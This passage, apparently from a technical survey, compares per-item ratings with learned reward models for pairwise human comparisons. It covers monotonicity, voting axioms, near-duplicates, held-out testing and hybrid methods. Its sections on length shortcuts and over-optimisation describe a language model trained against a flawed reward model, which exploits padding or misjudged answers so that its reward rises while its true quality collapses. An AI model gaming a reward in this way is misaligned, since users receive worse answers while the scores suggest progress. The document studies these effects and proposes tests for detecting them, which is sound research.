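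After video 2 beats video 3 once more, refitting the model with the usual penalty on the weights ($\lambda=1$) lowers video 3's score to −0.23, but it also lowers video 2's, to −0.02. The fit reduces the weight of video 3's topic, which lowers the scores of videos 4 and 5. Video 2 had tied with both of them, so its score falls too. Video 2 still rises relative to the other four videos and falls only relative to unrelated videos, whose scores stay at 0. The embeddings and the set of pairs come from one of Fageot and colleagues' proofs.

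Rating each item separately avoids this fault. Fageot and colleagues prove that a penalised Bradley-Terry fit with one score per item is monotone, however often people compare each pair. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia prove a stronger result for fits without a penalty. If the best-fitting scores are finite and unique, an extra win never lowers the winner's score or raises the loser's, relative to any other item's.

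For models that generalise, Fageot and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a win never to lower the winner's score, which they call a *diffusion embedding*. If you add any positive constant to the diagonal of the table of dot products between all the items and invert the result, the inverse must have no positive entries off the diagonal, and every row must have a positive sum. The name comes from an analogy in which a comparison moves heat from the loser to the winner. Similar items also exchange heat, but this exchange never leaves the winner colder than it was before the comparison.

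Describing each video by its channel alone satisfies the condition. Adding the topic can violate it, as in the five-video example. The running example also violates it, even with embeddings of equal length, because A and B have nothing in common while C resembles both. Fageot and colleagues drew random embeddings for up to 15 items and found that monotonicity was likely when there were many features per item and much rarer when items greatly outnumbered features. Reward models score far more answers than their embeddings have dimensions, so developers should not assume that these models are monotone.

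One remedy is to give each item a component of its own and divide the shared features by a constant $t$. With $t=2$ in the first example, *a*'s score rises after its win, by

$$0.5\left(1+\tfrac14-\tfrac12\right)=0.375 .$$

Fageot and colleagues prove that a large enough $t$ always works for a given set of comparisons. How large $t$ must be depends on the comparisons, so it needs checking again as they accumulate. A larger $t$ also weakens transfer. The remedy protects only items that people have compared, so an identical copy of *a* that nobody has compared would still fall by 0.125.

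Developers can test a neural network for the fault directly by adding one comparison, updating the network and checking whether the winner's score has fallen relative to a fixed set of unrelated answers.

### Which voting guarantees survive

Fitting one set of scores to many people's comparisons combines their preferences, as an election does, so researchers have tested the fits against standard requirements for voting systems. Noothigattu and colleagues consider four, and per-item fits meet two of them, monotonicity and *Pareto efficiency*. Pareto efficiency requires *a* to score at least as high as *b* if *a* beats *b* more often than it loses to *b*, and also has more wins and fewer losses than *b* against every other item. Per-item fits meet this requirement because, if *b* scored higher, swapping the two scores would fit the data better. This remains true with the usual penalty on the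 sum of squared scores, since the swap leaves that sum unchanged. Elo's running updates lack this guarantee, because a few recent results can outweigh a slightly better record.

Per-item fits can rank items against the majority. In Noothigattu and colleagues' example, *a* beats *b* 3–2, *a* beats *c* 3–2 and *b* beats *c* 10–1. The Bradley-Terry model scores *b* 0.32 higher than *a*, for the same reason it misranks Xing's three items. In random three-item datasets whose majorities formed a clear order, the fit departed from that order 16.6% of the time. The rate in real data could be higher or lower, because the researchers drew every combination of winning margins with equal probability.

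The fourth requirement, *separability*, is that if two datasets each rank one item above another, the merged data should too. Suppose one team of judges prefers *a* to *c* by 6–4 and *c* to *b* by 100–1. Another team also prefers *a* to *c* by 6–4, but prefers *b* to *a* by 100–1. Each team's scores put *a* above *c*. In the merged data, *c* beats *b* and *b* beats *a* almost every time, and the fit puts *c* about 3.9 above *a*. Noothigattu and colleagues consider this sensible, since two strong preferences outweigh one weak one, but it means that combining two datasets can reverse a ranking they agree on.

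### An item that everyone prefers can rank lower

Pareto efficiency no longer holds in general when the scores have to be a weighted sum of features. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give an example with one person and three items. To put numbers on it, suppose the first feature of an answer is its detail and the second its politeness, and the person's own weights are 0.5 and 1:

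| Answer | Features | Person's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| *b* | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| *c* | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The person always answers consistently and prefers *c* to *b*. If the fitted weights must have a length of 1, as in Hollender and Kraiczy's example, the weights with the lowest log-loss are about (0.998, 0.055), which rank *c* below *b*. Fitting with the usual penalty at $\lambda=1$ also ranks *c* below *b*. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on the weights to a budget. Answer *a* differs a lot from the other two, so predicting its comparisons correctly reduces the loss more than predicting the comparison between *b* and *c* correctly, and the fit puts nearly all the weight on detail.

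With one consistent person, enough repeated comparisons would outweigh the penalty and restore the right order. Disagreement between people makes the problem permanent. If some prefer *a* to *b* and others *b* to *a*, a large gap between their scores in either direction increases the loss, so the weights stay limited however much data there is. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) uses this to prove that linear scores fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss, or with many other convex losses, can reverse a unanimous preference.

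A version of their example has items at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Two thirds of people rank them in that order, and one third in the opposite order. The best weights are (0.47, 0), so the second feature doesn't affect the scores. We then add a near-copy of each item, at (1.99, 1), (0.99, 1) and (−0.01, 0.02). If the majority weights both features equally and the minority dislikes the first feature and ignores the second, everyone prefers the last copy to its original. But the new fit, with weights of about (0.46, 0.02), scores that copy 0.004 lower than the original.

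An error of 0.004 looks harmless, but a linear model makes the same mistake on large changes in the same direction. An item at (−1, 2) would score about 0.41 below (0, 0), although both groups prefer it. Training a language model on these scores would steer it away from a change that everyone wants. (The published proof contains an incorrect set of weights, but Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that correcting it preserves the result.)

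Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible models can still violate unanimous preferences. This holds for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for small ReLU networks of any fixed width if their parameters are bounded. They construct a special dataset for each model size, so the proofs don't show how often real reward models fail this way.

Nasipuri and colleagues measured this for linear models, using data from groups of five people who each ranked four statements written by a language model. In samples of 500 such groups, a linear Bradley-Terry model fitted to 768-dimensional embeddings reversed 2.2% of unanimous preferences and 22.7% of other majority preferences. Their alternative, which uses linear programming to penalise the weights directly for each agreed comparison they get wrong, reduced these figures to 0.4% and 1.7%.

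These reductions are impressive, but Nasipuri and colleagues counted the reversals on the same data they used for fitting. Each sample has only 1,500 independent score differences within questions, so 768 weights could memorise many of them. Counting reversals among held-out items that several people have ranked is a better check, and developers can run it on any reward model.

Ge and colleagues instead fill the ranking from the top. For each position, they consider the items that a linear function can place there without reversing a unanimous preference, and choose the one with the most majority wins. The resulting ranking also follows the majority order when that order is consistent and a linear function can express it. However, the method assumes that some linear function can reproduce each person's ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and change the data. They prove that,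 under suitable assumptions, linear fits respect unanimous preferences if the differences between compared items all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. Real comparisons don't meet this condition, but developers could choose or reweight pairs to get closer to it.

### Near-duplicates

Adding copies of one item can change the order of the others. Suppose vanilla beats chocolate, chocolate beats mint and mint beats vanilla, each two times in three. All three flavours get the same score. If nine more brands of identical chocolate ice cream are added and every pair is compared equally often, vanilla usually beats ten opponents and loses to one, while mint usually loses to ten and beats one. The fit then puts vanilla 0.52 above the chocolates and mint 0.52 below them. It predicts that vanilla beats mint 74% of the time, but the true figure is still 33%.

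The copies matter because they change the average opponent, and the fitted order follows average win rates. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, extra copies would leave the gaps between scores unchanged, apart from small effects of noise and the penalty. Rating systems and learned models share this fault. Even if a learned model gives the ten identical chocolates a single score, it arrives at the same fit, because the loss still counts their comparisons ten times. Someone who wanted vanilla to win could exploit this by entering more chocolates.

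Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define approximate clones as items that are close under some distance measure and that every judge values almost equally. They prove that the standard penalised fit is not robust to adding such clones. They propose a weighted fit that gives less weight to items that resemble many others and more to unusual ones. In the ice-cream example, giving each of the ten chocolates a weight of one tenth makes them count as one flavour, so all the scores are equal again.

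Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust if each judge's scores change smoothly with an item's description. They also had language models judge answers to a single prompt, with and without extra clones, and trained standard and weighted neural networks on both datasets. The clones changed the standard network's scores significantly more. But the test was small, with one prompt and artificial judges, and the method depends on a good measure of similarity. If an embedding places "the drug is safe" next to "the drug is not safe", the method will weight two opposite answers as partial copies.

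A developer can check for the problem by grouping near-identical items, keeping one from each group and refitting. If the scores of unrelated items change by more than their standard errors, the duplicates were probably affecting those scores.

### Shortcuts such as length

A learned model can also reward a feature that people don't care about, if that feature happens to accompany what they do care about. Suppose people judge answers only by quality, but better answers tend to be longer, with a correlation of $\rho$ between the two. The model knows each answer's length exactly and has a noisy measure of its quality. If quality and length both have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has variance $\tau^2$, the best linear prediction of quality gives length a weight of

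$$\frac{\rho\,\tau^2}{1+\tau^2-\rho^2}.$$

With $\rho=0.5$ and $\tau^2=1$, the weight on length is 0.29. Adding one standard deviation of padding to an answer therefore raises its score by 0.29 without improving its quality. If the model could measure quality perfectly, it would give length no weight.

Accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs won't reveal this shortcut, because longer answers are usually better there too, so using length improves the predictions. The shortcut becomes harmful when a language model is trained to maximize the score, because lengthening an answer is easier than improving it. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement that language models got from training on learned rewards.

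The most direct test for reliance on length is to pad answers without adding information and check that the padded versions don't score higher on average. Another test is to split the held-out pairs by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter answer. A model that is right on 85% of the first group and 55% of the second is probably relying on length. The same tests work for other shortcuts, such as bullet points or a confident tone, but only if someone already suspects them.

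One remedy is to collect more pairs in which the shorter answer is better, so that length stops predicting the winner. Another is to add a separate term for length during training,

$$P(a\text{ over }b)=\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)+\gamma(\ell_a-\ell_b)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is an answer's length, and then use only $r$ to score answers. This is incomplete if $r$ can also work out the length from the text, so the padding test is still necessary afterwards. It can also go too far, because some long answers are better precisely because they cover more.

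Per-item ratings are not open to this kind of shortcut, because they ignore descriptions. But if the judges favour long answers, both methods will reproduce that bias. Showing the judges the padded answers as well reveals whether the preference for length comes from the model or from them. If the judges prefer the padding, their instructions need to change, because changing the model's features won't help.

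### Over-optimisation

Every score contains some error, so choosing the highest score favours answers whose errors are positive. Suppose that a score is the sum of quality and error, which are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 100 answers then has a score of about 3.5 on average, half from quality and half from error. That answer is still better than a typical one, but its score is about twice the real gain in quality.

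Selection can do real damage when a few answers fool the reward model completely. Suppose the model scores 999 answers in 1,000 perfectly, but gives the remaining one a score of 10 although its quality is −2. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a growing number of samples gives these averages:

| Answers sampled | Reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | −0.1 |

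The reward keeps rising while the quality rises and then collapses, which is called *over-optimisation*. The flaw would barely lower accuracy on a benchmark, because only 0.2% of random pairs contain a misjudged answer. Training a language model on the reward can be worse than sampling, because training makes the misjudged answers more common.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge every stage of training would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained other reward models on its labels. As they optimised against these imitations, the stand-in's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-*N* sampling, the change in that score followed

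$$d\,(c_1-c_2d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}},$$

where $d^2$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original language model, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d=c_1/(2c_2)$. Sampling 100 answers gives a $d$ of 1.9, and sampling 1,000 gives 2.4. Training by reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with $\ln d$ in place of the $d$ inside the brackets.

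More recent reward models are much more accurate, but Malik and colleagues found in 2025 that better accuracy does not guarantee better training results. One possible reason is that training pushes answers further from those in the benchmark than best-of-*N* sampling does. Their results don't show where quality peaks for current systems, so developers have to find that point for their own systems.

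The warning sign is a reward that keeps rising while people stop preferring the new answers. Developers can check for this by saving versions of the language model during training and having people compare the versions' answers to the same fresh prompts. An ordinary Bradley-Terry rating for each version works well here because there are only a few versions, each with many comparisons. If the ratings fall while the reward rises, training has gone too far.

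Developers can then return to an earlier version, sample fewer answers or increase the penalty for moving away from the original model. These measures limit the damage but don't correct the scores. To correct the scores, people have to judge some of the highest-scoring answers, so that developers can train the next reward model to avoid the mistakes that the search found. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from each score, as TrueSkill does, also helps, but only if the standard deviation is large for the answers that the model overrates.

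Rating systems share part of this problem. If 1,000 equally good items each have 20 comparisons, the standard error of each rating is about 78 points, so the luckiest item will typically appear about 250 points above average. Comparing the top items more often corrects this. A language model cannot search for flaws in a table of ratings in the same way, because each new answer starts at the default score. It can still learn to exploit the judges' biases if people compare its answers often enough.

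## Testing ratings and learned models on the same comparisons

Ratings and learned scoring functions fail in different ways, so the best way to choose between them is to hide some comparisons, fit both methods to the rest and see which predicts the hidden ones better. The result depends heavily on which comparisons are hidden.

### What to hold out

Hiding randomly chosen comparisons tests how well a method ranks items it was trained on, because most of the items also appear in training. Testing generalisation to new items requires excluding some items, and every comparison that involves them, from training.

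Suppose people make 1,000 random comparisons, and a researcher holds out 20% of the items. That leaves about 640 comparisons for training, 320 that pair a known item with a new one, and only 40 that pair two new items. On those 40, a rating system gives both items the same default score, so it predicts that each has a 50% chance of winning. A learned function can do better. In the running example, A's first win over B gave the linear model weights of (0.5, −0.5). Answer C = (0.9, 0.1) then scores 0.4, and another new answer, (0.1, 0.9), scores −0.4, so the model predicts that C wins 69% of the time.

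A rating system can also beat a coin toss on the 320 mixed pairs. If the known item is rated 200 points above the default, the system gives it a 76% chance of winning, and predicting that it wins will often be right. It is better to report mixed pairs separately because they partly test the ratings of known items.

A test is too easy if the test data closely resemble the training data. All judgements of the same pair should therefore go on the same side of the split, as should near-copies of an item. For language models, it is safest to hold out whole prompts. Even then, randomly chosen test items may resemble the training items more than future items will. In *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample* (2024), Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues trained models to order chest X-rays by patient age, using simulated comparisons among the younger half of the patients.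 All the models were worse at ordering the older half.

Both methods should get the same training comparisons and a separate set for choosing penalties and other settings. The rating system should also be a good one, because beating only Elo is weak evidence that a learned model is better than rating systems in general. Haak and Schaer found that a full Bradley-Terry fit ranked texts more accurately than Elo in every setting they simulated.

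### Measuring the predictions

*Accuracy* is the share of hidden comparisons in which the method gave the actual winner more than a 50% chance. A prediction of exactly 50% counts as half right. Predicting 50% for every comparison gives an accuracy of 50% and an average log-loss of 0.693.

Log-loss also penalises overconfidence. If a method assigns a probability of 70% to each of its predictions and 70% of them are correct, its log-loss is 0.61. If it assigns 99% with the same accuracy, its log-loss is 1.39, twice what it would get by assigning 50% every time.

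*Calibration* means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. To check it, a researcher can collect the predictions near 80% and see whether about 80% of them were right. A model can be well calibrated without telling better items from worse ones, since always predicting 50% is perfectly calibrated if the order of the two items is random. When a model is overconfident everywhere, dividing all its score gaps by one constant, fitted on separate data, often corrects most of the overconfidence without changing the accuracy.

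No method can reach 100% accuracy if people disagree. For a pair in which a random judge picks one item with probability $p$, let $q=|2p-1|$, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous choice. The best possible accuracy and the agreement $A$ between two random judges are

$$\text{best accuracy}=\frac{1+E[q]}{2},\qquad A=\frac{1+E[q^2]}{2},$$

where $E$ is the average over pairs. Since $q$ lies between 0 and 1, it follows that

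$$A\;\le\;\text{best accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

If two judges agree on 70% of pairs, the ceiling is therefore between 70% and 82%. It is 82% if all the pairs are equally hard, and 70% if people are unanimous on 40% of them and evenly split on the rest. A model that scores 68% may be almost perfect or have a lot left to learn, and only several judgements of each pair can show which. (A model that also knows who is judging can exceed this ceiling.)

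The test set also has to be large enough. With 1,000 hidden comparisons, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The true standard error is larger if a few held-out items appear in many of the comparisons, so resampling items is a better way to estimate it.

### Where the learning curves cross

A learned function needs few comparisons per item because all the items share the same weights. But it cannot capture anything that the item descriptions leave out, even with more data. A rating needs separate evidence about each item, but with enough comparisons it can reflect everything that affects the item's results. With many comparisons per item, ratings should therefore be more accurate than a learned function.

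Suppose there are 1,000 items whose true scores have a variance of 1 in log odds. A weighted sum of ten independent, equally important features explains 80% of this variance, and the other 20% has nothing to do with the descriptions. People compare random pairs and follow the Bradley-Terry model, and each item appears in $m$ comparisons. An average comparison then contributes about 0.18 units of information about a score gap, compared with 0.25 for an even match. If the opponents' scores are well known and the penalty matches the true variance, a rating has an expected squared error of about

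$$\frac{1}{1+0.18m}.$$

The learned function estimates ten weights from all $500m$ comparisons. If each feature has a variance of 1, its difference between two random items has a variance of 2, so each comparison contributes about 0.36 units of information about each weight. With a suitable penalty on the weights, the squared error is about

$$0.2+\frac{10}{12.5+180m}.$$

The table shows these errors and the accuracy they imply on new comparisons between known items, where the ceiling is 73%.

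| Comparisons per item | Error, ratings | Error, learned | Accuracy, ratings | Accuracy, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 58% | 69% |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 65% | 70% |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 67% | 70% |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 71% | 70% |
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 72% | 70% |

The errors are equal at about 22 comparisons per item. If the features miss a share $r$ of the variance, the curves cross at roughly

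$$m\approx\frac{1-r}{0.18\,r},$$

which is about 6 comparisons when the features miss half the variance and about 106 when they miss 5%. For pairs of new items, the curves never cross. The ratings stay at 50% however much data there is, while the learned function does about as well as on known items.

Accuracy understates the difference between the ratings and the learned function. At 200 comparisons per item, the ratings have about a seventh of the learned function's squared error but are only two or three percentage points more accurate. Detecting that difference in accuracy takes roughly 1,000 hidden comparisons, even if both methods are tested on the same ones.

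The example favors the learned function because ten weights are easy to estimate. With 768 equally important features, there would be nearly as many weights as items, and the learned function would lose most of its advantage.

### A simulated contest

Fageot and colleagues ran a similar test on artificial data. Each item's score combined a part computed from its features with a part specific to that item. They simulated 500 random comparisons among 25 items, or 40 per item, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. The simulated judges gave graded answers between −1 and 1, which carry more information than a simple choice between two items.

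Per-item ratings recovered the true scores more accurately than a features-only model when there were few features, and less accurately when there were many. This fits the calculation above, because each feature contributed about as much variance to the scores as the item-specific part. A features-only model therefore misses about half the variance with one feature but only about a tenth with nine. A model with both parts did best, as expected, since it matches how the data were generated.

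In a second experiment, with 20 items and 1,000 repetitions, each item belonged to a group, as videos belong to channels. Adding the group to the ratings greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed to reach a given error.

These experiments confirm that the crossover exists when its assumptions hold. But Fageot and colleagues gave the models exactly the features that had produced the scores, and they measured errors in scores instead of predicting hidden comparisons. With real items, nobody knows in advance how much of what determines the scores is missing from the descriptions.

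### Jokes and metaphors

*Predicting Humorousness and Metaphor Novelty with Gaussian Process Preference Learning* (Simpson, Do Dinh and colleagues, 2019) used two datasets of human judgements. The first had 4,030 short texts, mostly puns, with some proverbs and aphorisms. Each text appeared in 14 pairs, and five people judged which text in each pair was funnier. The second had 15,181 metaphors, each in 8.6 pairs on average. People judged which metaphor in a pair was more novel, with about 1.6 judgements per pair.

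One study compared a Gaussian process with a simple count-based score. An item's score was the number of times people chose it minus the number of times they rejected it, divided by the number of comparisons it appeared in. The Gaussian process described each text by the average of its word embeddings, sometimes with extra features such as how common its words were. In both datasets, the reference ranking was the count-based score computed from all the judgements.

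To test generalisation, they trained the Gaussian process on comparisons among 60% of the items and used it to rank another 20% that were unseen. With the best features, the rank correlation with the reference was 0.56 for both jokes and metaphors. Counts cannot rank items that have no comparisons. By contrast, when the jokes had one judgement per pair, a count-based ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the reference, although that figure is somewhat inflated because the reference includes the same judgement.

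Adding features did not always help. Adding word and word-pair frequencies to the embeddings raised the correlation for jokes from 0.53 to 0.56, but then adding the number of meanings per word lowered it to 0.54.

Simpson and colleagues then ranked the training items themselves, using between 5% and 100% of the training judgements. At 5%, each joke had about two judgements, and the Gaussian process was much better than counting. As the number of judgements grew, counting became as good as the Gaussian process on the jokes, and it was better when the researchers sampled whole pairs with all their judgements. The Gaussian process had a larger advantage on metaphors, which had fewer judgements each.

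The test favours counting at the end of the curve, so what looks like the crossover may not be one. The reference is a count, so counts from more of the same data must approach it. The Gaussian process would not match it exactly even with all the comparisons. Simpson and colleagues removed the features, which made the model a per-item rating, and trained it on all the comparisons. Its correlation with the reference was 0.92 for jokes and 0.74 for metaphors. These fall short of 1 partly because counts ignore the strength of an item's opponents. Testing the methods on held-out judgements would have avoided a reference that favours one of them.

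In the same experiment, spreading a small number of judgements over more pairs gave better rankings than collecting several for each pair, because more of the items then appeared in training.

### Which learned model

The choice of learned model can matter as much as the choice between a rating system and a learned model. *Ranking Creative Language Characteristics in Small Data Scenarios* (Siekiera, Köppel and colleagues, 2020) compares several models trained on the same jokes and metaphors, using smaller and smaller shares of the items. Because both items in a pair had to be in the training set, using 10% of the jokes left only about 1% of the pairs. The table shows rank correlations on the held-out jokes, averaged over three splits.

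| Share of jokes in training | 60% | 33% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs per joke (approximate) | 8.4 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Network based on BERT | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Small network on word embeddings | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Gaussian process on word embeddings | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

BERT, an early language model, gave the best result of the three with the most data and the worst with the least. The Gaussian process's result fell much less with less data, probably because it returns to a default when data is scarce. On metaphors, including in BERT's input which word was the metaphor raised its correlation from 0.38 to 0.53 at the largest training size, so a better description can help more than a different fitting method.

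Siekiera (2022), the published version of this work, reports larger gains for a combination of the small network and the Gaussian process than the 2020 version did, so some of these numbers may have changed. Current language models also produce much better embeddings, so ratings should now need more comparisons per item to match the learned models.

### Human comparisons of images and advertisements

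Bergström and colleagues tested predictions of hidden human judgements directly. They compared a linear model on embeddings with TrueSkill's per-item ratings on three datasets:

| Dataset | Items | Features | Comparisons | Comparisons per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted images | 100 | 63 | 27,730 | 555 |
| Political advertisements | 935 | 162 | 9,528 | 20 |
| Faces, judged by age | 6,072 | 75 | 110,349 | 36 |

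Bergström and colleagues held out 10% of the comparisons and let each method choose which of the remaining comparisons to learn from. On the advertisements and faces, the linear model improved quickly and then stopped, while TrueSkill improved much more slowly but kept going. The calculation predicts this pattern, though they do not report a point at which TrueSkill overtook the linear model. On the distorted images, the features worked well throughout, which makes sense because embeddings from an image network are good at detecting blur and noise.

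In another test, the methods learned from 10,000 comparisons among 3,000 faces, and the researchers then added 3,072 new faces. TrueSkill's error rose sharply, while the linear model's hardly changed.

One weakness of the test is that TrueSkill used its own rule for picking pairs, so the two methods did not learn from exactly the same comparisons. This difference is unlikely to explain the sudden rise in TrueSkill's error, because no choice of earlier pairs could have given it information about the new faces. TrueSkill's slower start could partly come from the choice of pairs or from updating its ratings after each comparison. Fitting a penalised Bradley-Terry model to the same pairs would have separated these explanations.

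Per-item scores can also cover new items if a model supplies the missing comparisons. In *Ranking Entities along Conceptual Space Dimensions with LLMs*, Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2024) trained language models to rank things such as foods by sweetness. One version scored each item directly. Another judged pairs, and a separate method turned the judgements into one score per item. Direct scoring worked well. Judging pairs gave the best overall results, but it requires several new judgements from the model for every new item.

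### Does better accuracy train a better language model?

These tests all measured rankings or predictions, and none involved training a language model on the resulting scores. Per-item ratings can't be used for that training, so the open question is whether a more accurate reward model is better to train on.

The evidence reported earlier is mixed: benchmark accuracy is a good guide to best-of-*N* sampling but a weaker one to the results of training.

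One reason is that accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. In the earlier example with two equally likely answers and $\beta=1$, a gap of 1 made the language model write A 73% of the time. A reward model with a gap of 0.01 has the same accuracy on this pair, but the language model would write A only 50.2% of the time. Pukdee and colleagues cite recent findings that rewards with a higher variance teach a language model more effectively.

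If all the gaps are too small by the same factor, a smaller $\beta$ corrects this completely, but it cannot help if the reward model separates answers well on some prompts and barely at all on others. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which evens out the prompts but also magnifies the noise in the scores where the gaps are tiny. Log-loss can reveal the problem, because a model with 90% accuracy and gaps near 0.01 has almost the same log-loss as one that predicts 50% for every comparison.

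A second reason is over-optimisation, which moves the language model towards answers unlike those in the hidden comparisons.

Developers can test whether held-out accuracy is a good way to choose a reward model by training copies of one language model with different reward models, keeping everything else the same, and asking people to compare the results. If the reward models with the best held-out accuracy also produce the language models people prefer, accuracy is a good enough guide for that system. Otherwise, developers should choose between reward models using the human comparisons.

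### Choosing a method

The table below applies these results to common situations. Its boundaries come mainly from the calculation with ten features, so they are rough. "Good descriptions" means that a learned function clearly beats 50% accuracy on pairs of held-out items.

| Comparisons per item | New items | Descriptions | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Rare | Good | Linear model or Gaussian process on the descriptions |
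| Fewer than 5 | Rare | Poor | Penalised Bradley-Terry ratings, and more comparisons |
| 5 to 100 | Rare | Good | Both methods, compared on hidden comparisons |
| 5 to 100 | Rare | Poor | Penalised Bradley-Terry ratings |
| More than 100 | Rare | Good or poor | Bradley-Terry ratings |
| Any number | Frequent, with time to compare them | Poor | Ratings that store uncertainty, such as Glicko or TrueSkill |
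| Any number | Frequent, needing a score at once | Good | Learned scoring function |
| About 1, as for language-model answers | Constant | Good | Reward model, tested on held-out prompts and then by training |

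## Combining ratings with learned models

A learned function is usually more accurate than ratings for items with few comparisons, but ratings overtake it as comparisons accumulate. The simplest way to combine them is to start each item's rating at the score the learned function predicts, then update that rating with the item's comparison results.

### Correcting a prediction with an item's own results

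Write each item's score as

$$s_i=f(x_i)+u_i ,$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the prediction from the item's description and $u_i$ is a correction stored for that item alone. A new item has a correction of zero, so it starts at its prediction instead of at a fixed default.

Suppose a learned function gives answer C a score of 0.40, and the errors of such predictions have a variance of 0.25. People then compare C 16 times with evenly matched opponents whose scores are already known. C wins slightly less than half of these comparisons, which on their own suggest a score of −0.20. An even comparison contributes 1/4 of a unit of information, so 16 of them contribute 4 units, and the variance of this second estimate is also about 0.25. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives

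$$\frac{0.40/0.25+(-0.20)/0.25}{1/0.25+1/0.25}=0.10 .$$

C's correction is therefore −0.30, and the variance of its score falls to 0.125.

If the prediction has variance $v$ and the item has $m$ even comparisons, the prediction's weight is

$$\frac{1/v}{1/v+m/4}=\frac{4/v}{4/v+m}.$$

The prediction thus counts as $4/v$ comparisons, which is 16 in this example. Its weight falls from 80% after 4 actual comparisons to 50% after 16 and 10% after 144. A constant default would count as only 4 comparisons if items' true scores have a variance of 1. With a default of 0, C's score after 16 comparisons would be −0.16, with a variance of 0.20.

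In the earlier calculation with ten features, ratings and the learned function each had a squared error of about 0.20 at 22 comparisons per item. Combining them would reduce the error to about 0.11. At 200 comparisons per item, the combination has an error of 0.024, against 0.027 for ratings alone, so the learned function helps little.

These gains depend on using the right $v$. If $v$ is too small, the system ignores good evidence about an item, and if it is too large, the system behaves like an ordinary rating system. One can estimate $v$ by predicting the scores of held-out items that have many comparisons. If the mean squared difference between the predictions and the unpenalised ratings is 0.30, and the ratings have an error variance of 0.05, then $v$ is about $0.30 - 0.05 = 0.25$.

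Glicko can use such a prediction without any change to its update rule. On the chess scale, C would enter at 1569 instead of 1500, with a rating deviation of 87 points. It is also possible to fit the prediction and the corrections together, by minimising

$$\sum_{\text{comparisons}}\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(s_{\text{winner}}-s_{\text{loser}})}\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2+\frac{1}{2v}\sum_i u_i^2$$

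with $f(x_i)=w\cdot x_i$. The last penalty is necessary because, as Fang and colleagues point out, per-item scores can absorb any feature that stays the same in every comparison. One could raise the weight on length by 1 and subtract each answer's length from its correction, and no score would change. The penalty on corrections settles the matter by attributing to the features whatever they can explain cheaply. Features that vary between comparisons, such as which answer appears first on the screen, are easier to separate from the items' own scores.

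The corrections can also help with monotonicity. Fageot and colleagues prove that a penalised fit is monotone if each item's score is a score for its class, such as a video's channel, plus a correction for the item. This holds whatever size the corrections are allowed to be.

Correcting a learned function's predictions takes little more work than fitting the function, so it is a sensible default when the descriptions are useful and items keep collecting comparisons. It achieves little for language-model answers that each appear in only one comparison. For example, when $v=0.25$, a single even comparison gets a weight of only 6%.

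### Rating first, then training a model on the ratings

Another approach is to rate a set of items densely and then train a model to predict the ratings from the items' descriptions. The trained model can score new items without the rating system.

Pipitone, Houir Alami and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *zELO* to train rerankers, models that score how relevant a document is to a search query. They developed the method at ZeroEntropy, which licenses the main model. For each of 112,000 queries, they used ordinary search methods to find 100 candidate documents. Three language models then judged one random pair of documents per query, and a smaller model learned to imitate their combined verdicts.

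The smaller model compared 400 pairs for each query, or about 8% of the 4,950 possible pairs. Pipitone and colleagues chose the pairs by arranging the documents in four random rings and comparing neighbours in each, so every document took part in eight comparisons. A single ring would leave some documents 50 steps apart, but four different rings provide many short paths between them. In their tests, this method recovered the ratings produced by a full set of comparisons faster than random pairs did. It also beat choosing pairs with similar current ratings, which is surprising because near-even comparisons are usually the most informative. One possible reason is that their model gives a probability for each pair, such as 90%, which gives more information about the size of the gap than a human judge's choice of winner.

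They fitted ratings to these comparisons with Thurstone's model, which matched the data better than Bradley-Terry. They then trained rerankers with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to predict the ratings, using squared error. A second round added comparisons for queries where the reranker had ranked the document people rated highest too low.

In ZeroEntropy's own tests, its larger reranker beat rival products in all six subject areas. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), who work for Cohere, which sells competing rerankers, tested 14 rerankers in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*. ZeroEntropy's three models came last when scored by a benchmark's human relevance labels, but two of them came first and second on a new measure based on a language model's judgements.

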